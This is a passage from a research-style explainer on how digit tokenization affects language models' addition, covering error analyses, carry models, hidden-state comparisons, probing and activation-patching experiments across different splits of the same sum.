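The token probabilities suggest that GPT-3.5 was guessing the first digit of the second token. Singh and Strouse propose that it chose a token with the right last two digits and a nearly random first digit, which would be right about 10% of the time, close to the 8.25% they observed. They estimated the entropy of this choice, a measure of uncertainty, to be at least 2.06 nats, with almost no difference between right and wrong answers. Ten equally likely tokens would give 2.30 nats. When the model was wrong, the right token was among its five most probable 49.6% of the time. Pure guessing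 among ten tokens would give 44%, so the right digit was slightly more probable than chance.

Common tokens weren't much of an attraction either. Of the ten tokens that differed only in the leftover digit, GPT-3.5 chose the most common about 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. (Singh and Strouse had no access to the training text, so they estimated how common a token was from how early the tokenizer had created it.)

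The derivation doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 got the seventh digit wrong only some of the time. That digit is exposed in the same way, because the 153 from the second pair is split between two answer tokens, with 15 in one and 3 in the next. It may be easier because any carry into it comes from the short tokens at the end, here 0 + 6, but nobody has tested this.

### Misaligned addends are not enough

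Misaligned addends, where tokens in the same position have different place values, don't alone cause GPT-3.5's failure. Among the 600 problems in the table's second row, GPT-3.5 solved at least 90.7% of those with addends of different lengths. In 352945618 + 8302080 = 361247698, for example, the first tokens are 352, which counts millions, and 830, which counts ten-thousands. To write 361, the model has to add only the 8 from 830 to 352 and include a carry from the digits that follow.

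This result also weakens Singh and Strouse's view that GPT-3.5 doesn't convert between groupings within a forward pass. The model can't have solved sums like this one by adding whole tokens, so it must have done some regrouping internally.

The answer's extra digit isn't enough to cause the failure either. With commas, GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of the 1,300 problems, so it solved at least 375 of the 400 whose answers have the extra digit.

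The failures differ from the successes in whether the answer's tokens line up with those of the longer addend. GPT-3.5 may have used the longer number as a frame and fitted the shorter one into it. This explanation was made to fit the results, so it needs a new test, which other splits of the same sum provide. The table assumes that the model starts from the sum of the first tokens.

| Question tokens | Answer tokens | Sum of the first tokens | Left over for the second answer token | Exposed digits |
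|---|---|---|---|---|
| 830, 208, 0 + 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 | 1182 | 2 | Fourth |
| 830, 208, 0 + 352, 945, 6 | 11, 831, 536 | 1182 | 82 | Third and fourth |
| 83, 020, 80 + 35, 294, 56 | 118, 315, 36 | 118 | Nothing | None |
| 8, 302, 080 + 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 | 11 | Nothing | None |

The third row is the most useful test because it aligns all the tokens, keeps the answer in its canonical split, and avoids the familiar comma groups. This split suits only sums with a longer answer, so the worked examples should reveal the answer's length in every condition.

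### Carries at the ends of tokens

GPT-3.5's other errors, made when the answer was no longer than the longer addend, were different in that nearly all were off by one. Without commas, 53 of the 56 errors were off by one, 51 of them in the last digit of a token. With commas, 24 of the 25 were off by one, all in the last digit of a token, where only eight to ten of those 24 would be expected by chance. In every off-by-one case, the model ranked the right token second, so it was choosing between two neighbouring answers rather than among ten.

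We would expect this pattern if the model added in columns of three-digit chunks, because a mistaken carry from one chunk changes the last digit of the chunk to its left. But the evidence that the errors move with the token boundaries is weaker than it looks. Of the 900 problems without a longer answer, 500 have nine-digit answers, whose tokens end in the same places under either grouping. Only the other 400 can show whether the errors move, and Singh and Strouse don't report those separately. Another check would be whether the chunks to the right of each error add up to about 1,000. An error in the final digit of the whole number can't come from a carry, so it needs its own category.

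Singh and Strouse also found no trend in accuracy as the number of carries rose from one to seven. For the plain format, they left out sums with longer answers because the model got most of them wrong. The result doesn't show that carries are easy, since most can be identified from a single column. For example, a column with 8 and 7 produces a carry whatever digits are to its right.

The kind of carry may affect accuracy more than the number of carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested Olmo 3 at three stages of training, on sums of two to six digits. Accuracy was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, when a carry ran through every digit. It was lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, when the digits looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but didn't. Familiarity may have helped with the long chains, since sums such as 9999 + 1 are common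 examples. That sum was the only four-digit test problem that appeared in the model's public post-training data.

### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

In the largest error analysis, *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues tested seven systems on adding two numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 problems with two random addends of that length. The prompt asked for only the sum. When scoring, they ignored commas and accepted a reply if any number in it was correct.

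Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually computed the sum in Python. It still failed when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

Bie and colleagues classified the wrong answers using an exact test for each type of error. An answer counts as a misalignment error if its first six digits match those of the sum with one addend shifted by up to ten places. Answers that repeat an addend don't count. Shifting the first addend of the usual example by three places gives 8302080000 + 3529456 = 8305609456, so any wrong answer starting with 830560 would qualify. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

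An error counts as a close carry if the first wrong digit is one too high and the next column totals 9, or one too low and the next column totals 10. Off-by-one errors in random places would meet this condition about one time in ten. A third category, runaway errors, covers answers at least 50% longer than the correct one.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit a misalignment or a close carry |
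|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

The two categories rarely overlap. Across all the models, 8,081 answers fit only the misalignment category, 9,347 fit only the close carry category, and 543 fit both. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

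Newer models may no longer make GPT-5's errors. In the short arithmetic tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit multiplications right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, though those tests didn't include long addition.

### Which close carries go wrong

Bie and colleagues propose a very simple model of close carry errors, in which the language model makes an error at each close carry with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* close carries without an error is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, with *p* = 2% and 15 close carries, it would be 74%.

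They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. For each model, they kept only the sums it solved or got wrong through a close carry error. They chose *p* to match the model's error rate, then compared how many close carries it handled correctly before its first error with the number the formula predicts. The two often matched closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

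By contrast, a model that uses one-digit lookahead should have trouble with only some of the close carries, because the method doesn't account for any carry into the next column.

| Digits in the next column add up to | Carry into that column | Column total | Equal-risk model | One-digit lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 9 | Same risk | No error |
| 9 | No | 9 | Same risk | Errors |
| 9 | Yes | 10 | Same risk | Errors |
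| 10 | No | 10 | Same risk | No error |

A third account comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. They propose that a model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the digit sums of the next three columns, then

carry potential = *s*₁/10 + *s*₂/100 + *s*₃/1000 + …

Errors occur when noise in the estimate pushes it across a whole number. For two addends, the close carries are the cases in which the potential is at least 0.9 and below 1.1, and errors are more likely the closer the potential is to 1. Wen and colleagues put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05, based on Qwen3 4B's sums of three ten-digit numbers. With that much noise, a potential of 0.91 would lead to an error about 4% of the time and a potential of 0.99 about 42% of the time. The error rates they measured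 rose sharply near whole numbers, as this account predicts.

To compare the three accounts, a researcher could sort close carries by the four rows of the table and, within each row, by distance from the threshold. None of the accounts involves token boundaries, and Wen and colleagues studied a model with single-digit tokens. In a model with three-digit tokens, about two thirds of carries stay inside a token, where the model works out all the digits in one pass. GPT-3.5's errors suggest that carries between tokens are more likely to fail. If so, regrouping the digits should change which close carries fail, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Claude Opus 4.1 would be a good model to check because it has multi-digit tokens and mostly makes this kind of error.

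### Shifted addends and the three-digit cycle

Misalignment errors have a clearer link to tokenization. The most common shift was three places in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and one place in the Gemini and Gemma models. In both groups, the shift is the length of one token, as if the model had miscounted the tokens.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the addends' length was a multiple of three, especially for longer numbers. Bie and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which detects regular repetition, to each model's misalignment rate across lengths. They found a peak at a period of three digits for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but none for the models with single-digit tokens. They suggest that mixing tokens of different lengths makes misalignment worse. Multi-digit tokens may still help overall, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors.

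GPT-5's cycle probably has a different cause from the fourth-digit failure in GPT-3.5, though the two look similar. In *AI-rithmetic*, both addends always had the same length, so their tokens lined up. When the answer had an extra digit, its tokens were one place out of line with the addends'. This misalignment is about equally common at any length, so it can't produce a three-digit cycle.

A likelier cause is the short token at the end of the number. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator to Llama 3.1, explains the difficulty. When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, the fourth digit from the left is always in the second token, but the model needs to know the number's length to find the thousands digit. If the length is a multiple of three, every token has three digits and the thousands digit is the last digit of the second-to-last token. For other lengths, the model must also account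 for the size of the last token.

This explanation may not fit Claude Opus 4.1, which may group digits from the right, as Buckley found for Claude 3. Its short token would then come first, and every later token would have a fixed place value. Something else would have to cause its three-digit cycle, such as having a short token at all.

### Turning the length effect into an experiment

Comparing numbers of different lengths doesn't isolate the effect of the split, because the researcher can't change the canonical split without also changing the problem. A 31-digit number has one more digit and one more token than a 30-digit number, and the sum has one more column to get wrong. More digits don't always make a sum harder, since Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to do better on 33-digit numbers than on 31-digit ones. But when the length is divisible by three, the canonical groups are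 also the groups that commas would produce, so familiarity could explain the advantage.

Retokenization can distinguish between these explanations because it changes the split while keeping the digits the same. Llama 3.1 8B suits this test because it groups digits from the left and scored 36.5% on ten-digit problems in *Broken Tokens?*, which leaves room to improve or get worse. The researcher would split both addends the same way and keep the answer's split constant. The table shows one addend in each condition.

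| Number | Tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 412305118 | 412, 305, 118 | Canonical, with only full tokens |
| 412305118 | 41, 230, 511, 8 | Adds a short last token |
| 412305118 | 412, 30, 5, 118 | Control with four tokens and a full last token |
| 8492079913 | 849, 207, 991, 3 | Canonical, with a short last token |
| 8492079913 | 8, 492, 079, 913 | Moves the short token to the front |
| 008492079913 | 008, 492, 079, 913 | Removes the short token by adding zeros |

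If a short last token causes misalignment errors, the second split should produce more of them than the third, and the last two splits should each produce fewer than the fourth. If any short token causes them, moving it to the front won't reduce the errors, but adding zeros will. If the errors depend on the number of digits, they should vary little across splits. The zeros change the text, so the condition that adds them needs its own copy test and worked examples.

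The closest existing experiment is Hugging Face's test of Llama 3, in which the benefit of grouping digits from the right rose and fell as the numbers got longer, repeating every three digits. When the addends' length was a multiple of three and the answer wasn't longer, both groupings gave the same results, so the code evidently changed only the split. But Hugging Face reported only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the extra errors were shifted addends, missed carries or something else.

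The size of the shift allows a more direct test. If models misalign numbers because they lose track of a token, splitting every number into pairs of digits should make two-place shifts the most common. None of the models in *AI-rithmetic* uses two-digit groups by default, so this prediction goes beyond the data that suggested it. An unfamiliar split may well lower accuracy, but that matters less here because the test compares the kinds of error rather than the total number of errors. If three-place shifts remained the most common, the current split couldn't be their cause, though a habit learned from three-digit tokens during training could be.

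## Comparing the model's internal activity across splits

Classifying a model's errors can show where it goes wrong under each split, but not whether it uses the same procedure under both. Suppose Llama 3.1 adds equally well whether numbers like 8302080 are split as 830, 208, 0 or as 8, 302, 080. It may rebuild its usual tokens in the first few layers and then add as normal, or it may use two different procedures that are about equally reliable. Unequal scores are also ambiguous, because a new split can interfere with reading the digits or with adding them.

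With an open-weight model, a researcher can examine the computation between input and output. The network is a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a large set of units called neurons processes each token's state separately. In 8302080+3529456=, the model produces the first answer token from the hidden state at the equals sign, so attention has to bring information about the digits there.

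This helps with ambiguous errors such as 11831436, where the second answer token is 314 instead of 315. The researcher can check whether the state on the pass that produced 314 contained the 8 at the end of 208, and whether it contained any sign of a carry. If it contained the 8 but no sign of a carry, the error probably occurred in the computation.

### Matching positions

Two splits of a number rarely have tokens that correspond one to one, and their token counts often differ. To follow a digit from one split to another, the researcher has to use its place value. The table shows this for the thousands digit of 8302080, which is 2.

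| Split | Token with the thousands digit | Where the digit is in the token |
|---|---|---|
| 830, 208, 0 | Second, 208 | First |
| 8, 302, 080 | Second, 302 | Last |
| 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | Fourth, 2 | Alone |

Whole states call for a stricter rule. They are comparable only where both runs have processed the same characters, because a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The left-to-right split has boundaries after the third, sixth and seventh digits, and the right-to-left split has them after the first, fourth and seventh. The splits share no boundary inside the number, so the only comparable positions are the end of each addend, the plus sign and the equals sign. At the end of the addend the tokens still differ (0 in one run and 080 in the other), so the best place to compare is the equals sign, or the last token before the reply if the prompt uses a chat format.

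The answer's split should also stay the same. If the model is about to write 118 in one run and 11 in the other, the states will differ for that reason alone. The earlier example 83020805 + 35294561 = 118315366 avoids this problem, because its answer starts with 118 under either grouping.

### How far a new split moves the hidden state

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of splits on hidden states in OLMo 2 7B at successive points in its pretraining. They took the state *h* at the last token of the prompt, in each layer, and subtracted the state that the canonical split gave:

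*x* = *h*(new split) − *h*(canonical split)

They then averaged *x* over many random splits and took the length of the average vector. Differences in random directions cancel out in the average, so this length measures a consistent shift. The variance of *x* measures the scatter around that average. As training went on, the average vector got shorter in every layer they plotted except the last, where it got longer. It didn't shrink to zero in the other layers, so the model still distinguished between splits to some degree.

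As a baseline, they kept the canonical tokenizer and added typos, either doubling a letter or replacing it with one next to it on the keyboard. The displacement followed the same pattern, shrinking in all the plotted layers but the last. The model therefore seems to have become less sensitive to small disturbances in general, not only to changes in token boundaries.

The growth in the last layer is hard to interpret. According to Jain and colleagues, that layer's state differs from the previous one only by a normalization step, which divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each component by a learned weight. When a displacement shrinks before this step and grows after it, the growth may reflect only a change of scale, because the measure doesn't divide *x* by the typical size of the states.

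These results can't simply be carried over to arithmetic, because the prompts were Python programming tasks. Typing errors would also be a poor baseline for sums, since changing a digit changes the problem. A more useful one is the distance between two different problems under the canonical split:

relative displacement = |*h*(sum, new split) − *h*(sum, canonical split)| / |*h*(other sum, canonical split) − *h*(sum, canonical split)|

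A ratio near 0 would mean that the split hardly changes the state in that layer, and a ratio near 1 would mean that regrouping the digits moves the state as far as changing the problem does. The other sum can differ by one digit or by many, and trying both gives a sense of scale. An overall change in the size of the states cancels out in the ratio.

Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, changed the spacing or naming style in computer code, which alters the tokens but not the program's meaning. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's states at the last token of each changed stretch, before and after the change, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Similarity was almost zero at the input, high in the middle layers and lower again at the end. It stayed low in the middle layers for a few spacing changes, including some of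 those that most often altered whether the models' output was correct. Because the changes affected characters as well as tokens, these results are only indirect evidence about splits.

The similarity curve for sums would start differently from Li and colleagues' curve. They compared different tokens, which start from different vectors, but the equals sign is the same token in both runs. In a Llama model, its state is identical at the input and can diverge only after attention brings in information about the digits. High similarity in the early layers therefore doesn't show that the model has reconciled the two splits.

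Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Readout* that two states can be highly similar later on just because the model is about to write the same digit. Low similarity in direction is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information along different directions. Some widely used similarity scores can't detect a difference in direction, since they give the same result for identical and rotated directions.

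### Does the model rebuild its usual tokens?

Jain and colleagues' results are consistent with the model partly undoing an unusual split, but they don't show how. Yang and colleagues found that early layers rebuild words, which may explain the results for words. They gave three models questions split into single characters and compared the hidden states with the vectors each model looks up for its input tokens. They counted a canonical token as recovered if its vector was among the five best matches at any position.

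| Model | Canonical tokens recovered, at best layer | Change in accuracy with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | −2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | −35.8 points |

The figures are for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. To test whether the models used the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the states of its characters. This cut accuracy sharply when they started in early layers but had little effect when they started in late ones. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers also reduced recovery. In a question about the capital of France, blocking it only among the letters of "France" lowered the probability of "Paris" from 99.98% to 18%. Most of the other likely answers were also capitals, so the model still processed the question as one about a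 capital but no longer identified the country.

There is good evidence that early attention helps rebuild words. But token recovery predicts robustness poorly across model families, since Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama yet lost far less accuracy.

These results don't cover numbers specifically. Yang and colleagues used four test sets of general-knowledge, science or common-sense questions, and they report no separate results for digits. Only the Llama model has multi-digit tokens to rebuild, since Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 use single-digit tokens. The length of Llama's number tokens shouldn't be an obstacle, because the model recovered 83% of three-character tokens.

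With numbers, recovery could reduce accuracy. If Llama received 8, 302, 080 and rebuilt 830 and 208, it would bring back the misalignment that the new split was meant to remove. The large gain from right-to-left grouping in *Broken Tokens?* suggests that Llama 3.1 doesn't fully rebuild the original tokens, since doing so should have left accuracy about the same. A direct test would apply Yang and colleagues' method to the states at 302 and 080 and look for 830 and 208, with random three-digit tokens as a baseline. The same test on single digits might help explain why Llama 3 did so badly with them.

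### Reading digits with probes

Probes can show more specifically what a state contains. The researcher trains one probe for each digit of the answer and of the addends, in each layer, and compares the layers at which the digits become readable. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) shows what to expect for simple sums. At the token before a three-digit answer, the states for different hundreds digits were mixed together in layer 15 and had separated into a rough circle by layer 25. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written in symbols, in Python and as word problems, and found that the answers became readable at a consistent layer across all three. Both studies kept their sums below 1,000, and the second used only models that represent each of these numbers as one token, so it did not test numbers split into several tokens.

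A stricter comparison trains a probe on one split and tests it on the other. If a probe trained on canonical splits can also read the digits after regrouping, the model represents them along similar directions in both runs. If it fails but a probe trained on the new split succeeds, the model still encodes the digits, but differently. If both fail, the digits may be missing, or the probe may be the wrong type for how they are encoded. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the input vectors of number tokens follow wave-like patterns, and that probes designed for such patterns read the numbers almost perfectly in several models where earlier methods had done much worse. One model, OLMo 2 32B, didn't fit the pattern, so a probe that works on one model may not work on another.

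A visible pattern in number vectors also doesn't guarantee that a probe can read digits from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined. The patterns were stronger in an LSTM, an older type of network, than in a transformer, the type behind current language models. Yet a probe could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors better than chance, because the vectors for numbers with the same last digit were too spread out for the probe to separate one digit from another.

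Fu and colleagues also found that tokenization affects which patterns a model learns. They trained transformers from scratch on addition, either with numbers of up to nine digits, which took several tokens, or with numbers below 1,000, which took one. After training on long numbers, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. After training on short ones they did little better than chance, and the patterns depended on the random start and the training algorithm. The proposed reason is that in a long sum each answer token *c* comes from the addend tokens *a* and *b* above it and a carry:

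*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

"Mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits, and a model that has to do this benefits from vectors that repeat with the digits. When each number is one token and sums stay below 1,000, the model never has to drop any digits. Tokenization may not be the only cause, because the short task had only about 500,000 distinct problems and the model was trained on each roughly a thousand times.

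The formula holds only when the tokens line up by place value. Retokenization can restore this alignment, but each token keeps the vector the model learned for it in training. The token 302, for example, has the same vector in every split that contains it.

### Separate neurons for each answer digit

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so the next step is to change the activity and see whether the answer changes as predicted. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) did this for individual digits of the answer. They used three-digit sums with three-digit answers and no carries. For each digit position, they looked for neurons whose activity depended strongly on the digits being added there. Then they ran the model on two sums and, at the last token of the prompt, copied the activity of one group of neurons from the second run into the first.

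For example, the first sum might be 123 + 456 = 579 and the second 123 + 562 = 685. If the units neurons control only the units digit, copying their activity from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 579 to 575. Copying the activity of the hundreds neurons instead should change it to 679. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the predicted answer rose and, in brackets, how often it became the model's answer.

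| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 (51%) | 22.8 (33%) | 45.6 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.2 (24%) | 17.7 (15%) | 29.7 (33.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27.8 (44%) | 42.6 (54%) | 37.4 (51.5%) |

These models write all three digits as one token, so the tokenizer can't be separating the digits. But the separation is far from clean. In Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 57 to 79 percentage points of probability, and about 25 to 30 of those points went to numbers that weren't any combination of the two answers' digits. The groups are also large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belong to one of them.

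Carries seem to depend on something other than the units neurons. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of those neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, the probability rose mainly for 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, and much less for 582, which has both.

The groups were different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. The hundreds group took up 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer, the tens group was large in only four layers, and there was no units group. This agrees with the results of the probes that Baeumel and colleagues later applied to models trained with separate question and answer splits. Copying the hundreds group raised the probability of the second sum's hundreds digit by around 90 percentage points, but this is unsurprising because it changed most of the neurons.

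Because every answer was a single three-digit token, the results don't show whether the "hundreds" neurons handle the hundreds digit of the number or the first digit of a token. A longer answer could distinguish the two. For example, when 11,831,536 is split into 118, 315 and 36, the 5 is the hundreds digit of the number but the last digit of its token. If copying the activations of the "units" neurons changes the 5, the neuron groups follow position in the token. This result seems more likely, because the vocabulary has only one entry for 315, wherever it appears in a number.

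### Patching one split's activity into another

Baeumel and colleagues' method is a form of activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model (the donor) into another (the receiver). It would also work between splits, but no published study appears to have patched between two splits of the same sum. *Beyond the Readout* comes closest, with sums given to Gemma 4 12B as either text or an image.

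Juan and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the hidden state that carry the answer, so that swapping the values along them between two runs swaps the answers. They did this separately for text and images, at the token before the answer. Directions learned from one format were, on average, 53.2% as effective in the other format as that format's own directions. After a rotation and a change of scale, fitted on some problems and tested on others, this rose to 91.4%, but a random rotation didn't work. The two formats mostly shared one arrangement of numbers, but in different coordinates, so without the correction they would have looked about half separate. A patch between splits could fail for the same reason.

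The choice of position to patch also matters. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) patched a digit in the sum of 5678 and 1234 in Mistral 7B. Replacing the state of the final 8 with that of the final 9 in 9999 had the same effect as changing 5678 to 5679, even though a probe could find the value 9999 in the replacement state. If Llama behaves similarly, moving the state of 302 to the position of 208 would mostly change the number, not the split, which is another reason to patch at the equals sign. The prompts don't need equal lengths for this, since *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied states from various positions in one prompt into the last position of a different one.

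Replacing the whole state at the equals sign is too easy a test, though. Both runs use the same weights, so the remaining layers will process the new state as they would have in the donor's run, apart from anything they still read from the receiver's question. In late layers, the patch will succeed even if the two splits led to that state in completely different ways. Patching only part of the state, such as one group of neurons, is more informative because the model then has to combine the donor's part with the rest of the receiver's state.

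Suppose the receiver is 83020805 + 35294561 = 118315366, grouped from the left, and the donor is 64120735 + 81530142 = 145650877. The first answer tokens are 118 and 145. The researcher uses only left-to-right runs to identify the neurons that control the last digit of the first answer token, then copies their activity at the equals sign from the donor to the receiver. In Llama 3 8B, layers 15 to 24 are a sensible range because Baeumel and colleagues found that the addends' digits reach the equals sign around layer 15 or 16.

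| Donor sum | Donor's split | Neurons copied | Predicted first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 118 |
| 64120735 + 81530142 | From the left | Last-digit group | 115 |
| 64120735 + 81530142 | From the right | Last-digit group | 115 if both splits use these neurons alike |
| 83020805 + 35294561 | From the right | Last-digit group | 118 |
| 64120735 + 81530142 | From the right | Equally many others, chosen at random | 118 |

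If the third row gives 118 or an unrelated number while the second gives 115, the splits use these neurons differently. The fourth row checks whether crossing between splits is disruptive in itself. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used the same kind of control when it patched between training stages of one model. It measured the effect as

effect = *m*(other problem) − *m*(same problem),

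where *m* is the log-probability of the predicted digit minus that of the original one. This picks up a shift towards 115 even if 118 remains the most probable token. Only 15 of that study's 128 pairs of problems were usable, so a researcher should prepare many more pairs than the analysis needs.

The patch between splits should be judged against the patch within one split, which in Llama 3 8B changed the units digit as predicted only 51% of the time. Juan and colleagues' measure of recovery does this:

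recovery = (between splits − random neurons) / (within one split − random neurons)

If the success rate were 41% between splits, 51% within one split and 1% for random neurons, recovery would be (41 − 1)/(51 − 1), or 80%. Recovery should be measured both ways between splits, because in Juan and colleagues' experiment, directions learned from images worked better on text than directions learned from text worked on images. The donor should be a real sum rather than random noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that these two kinds of donor can give different results for addition and subtraction in GPT-J.

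The same method could test carries. Changing one digit of the receiver gives 83920805 + 35294561 = 119215366, which starts with 119 instead of 118. Grouped from the left, the first tokens are enough to get 119, since 839 + 352 = 1191 and the carry stays inside the token. Grouped from the right, the first tokens give only 83 + 35 = 118, and the carry has to cross a token boundary from the next pair, 920 + 294.

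Because the digit groups don't seem to contain carries, the researcher would have to search, as Juan and colleagues did, for directions that turn 118 into 119 when patched within one split. If the same directions work between splits, the model represents carries between tokens and carries inside a token alike. If they work within each split but fail between splits, even after a fitted rotation, the model probably handles the two kinds of carry differently.

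## What a difference, or no difference, shows about the algorithm

Even a well-controlled retokenization experiment yields only accuracies and errors, while the question is usually about a procedure inside the model. Four ways of getting from one to the other are tempting:

- Accuracy depends on the split, so the model has no general algorithm.
- The errors are regular, so it has one.
- Accuracy returns when the model rewrites the problem, so the computation was intact all along.
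- Accuracy is the same under every split, so the algorithm is abstract, meaning that it works on the numbers themselves and not on particular tokens.

All four are partly right, but none is safe without further evidence. Two toy programs help to show why.

### Two toy adders

Each program has a reader, which turns tokens into digits with place values, and a part that does the adding.

The column adder always adds and carries correctly, but its reader gives every token three places, regardless of how many digits the token has. This causes no error when the short token comes first, but the reader inserts zeros when it comes last.

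| Tokens | What the reader passes on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 302, 080 + 3, 529, 456 | 8302080 + 3529456 | 11831536, correct |
| 830, 208, 0 + 352, 945, 6 | 830208000 + 352945006 | 1183153006, wrong |

If the addends have seven to nine digits and every combination of lengths is equally common, this program would solve every problem when the digits are grouped from the right. When they are grouped from the left, it would solve only the one in nine problems where both addends have nine digits.

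The shortcut adder has a perfect reader, which recovers the digits and their places from any split, but its method of adding is crude. It looks up the sum of each pair of digits in a table and handles carries by one-digit lookahead, adding 1 to a column if the two digits in the column to its right add up to 10 or more. It therefore fails when a column that adds up to 9 receives a carry. For 246 + 155 it gives 301 instead of 401, whether the tokens are 246 and 155 or six single digits. Under every split, it gets about 75% of sums right for random seven-digit numbers and about 40% for random twenty-digit numbers.

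A general algorithm gives correct answers for all inputs of a kind, so the column adder has one and the shortcut adder doesn't. One could also fairly say that the shortcut adder has a faulty algorithm, and in real models "faulty algorithm" and "set of heuristics" may mean the same thing. Researchers who make a claim about a model's algorithm should therefore specify which sums the procedure would get right if it ran without noise.

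### When accuracy depends on the split

The best argument for the first inference rests on defining a general procedure as one that works on every token sequence that spells two numbers. By that definition, a model that fails on some of these sequences doesn't have a general procedure.

But the definition requires a model to handle splits it was never trained on. A calculator that accepts 1.5 and rejects 1,5 can still add, and a model can have a procedure that is fully general for canonical splits but fails on others. The column adder supports the stronger claim that accuracy can depend on the split even when the addition is flawless. It scores one in nine under left-to-right grouping entirely because of how it reads the input.

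In *Broken Tokens?*, regrouping the digits roughly doubled Llama 3.1's accuracy on ten-digit problems, so its low score with the canonical tokenization badly understated what the weights could do. The model still failed on about 30% of the problems with the digits regrouped, so the improvement doesn't show that it adds column by column.

A difference between strict splits shows that at least part of the model's processing depends on the tokens and not just on the digits they spell, because the characters and the weights are the same.

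### When the errors are regular

Singh and Strouse call GPT-3.5's fourth-digit errors "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm", noting that cognitive scientists often treat stereotyped errors as evidence of systematic processing. The errors are good evidence that GPT-3.5 isn't loosely matching whole problems to memorized ones.

Regular errors are much weaker evidence for a general algorithm, because both toy adders make perfectly regular errors. The column adder's wrong answers always contain misplaced digits, and the shortcut adder's first wrong digit is always one too low. GPT-3.5's errors were regular only in their position, and the wrong digit itself was close to random. This would fit a model that has working rules for the last two digits of the token and none for the first.

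Bie and colleagues found errors that were just as easy to describe, mostly shifted addends and close carries, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that current models have not found reliable implementations of addition and resort to error-prone strategies. A strategy can be both systematic and unreliable, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

The carry potential that Wen and colleagues propose is harder to classify. Without noise, rounding it down gives the right carry for every sum, so the procedure is general. But the potential at the first digit is exactly 1 in 199999 + 200001 and 0.99999 in 199999 + 200000, and this gap shrinks as the numbers get longer. A model with limited precision eventually can't separate such cases reliably, so in practice the procedure must fail on long numbers.

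Wen and colleagues also have causal evidence for a continuous quantity, which error patterns alone could not have provided. They took the direction in Qwen3 4B's final layer from states with a lower carry to states with a higher one, and pushed individual states along it. This changed the model's digit, and states near a threshold needed a smaller push than states far from one.

### When accuracy returns after rewriting

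GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all its lost accuracy when it repeated the problem with commas in the numbers before answering. Since neither the weights nor the numbers had changed, this suggests that the model could already add and that only the way the digits were grouped had lowered its accuracy.

This interpretation would be correct for the column adder. But rewriting the problem would raise accuracy just as much for a third program that has rules for adding tokens that line up and none for tokens that don't. This program would improve because it could apply rules it never used on the original problem, not because it could now read the input to a computation that was already intact.

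Rewriting the problem also changes the answer's tokens, which define the task according to Baeumel and colleagues. After GPT-3.5 repeats the problem with commas, it has to produce 11 instead of 118, and it works from different tokens. Recovery therefore shows that the model can rewrite the problem and solve the rewritten version. It doesn't show whether the failed attempt used the same computation. Patching between splits is a better way to test that.

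### When every split gives the same accuracy

We would expect equal accuracy from a model that first works out the numbers and then adds them. An algorithm tied to particular tokens should become less accurate when those tokens change, so inferring an abstract algorithm from equal accuracy seems reasonable.

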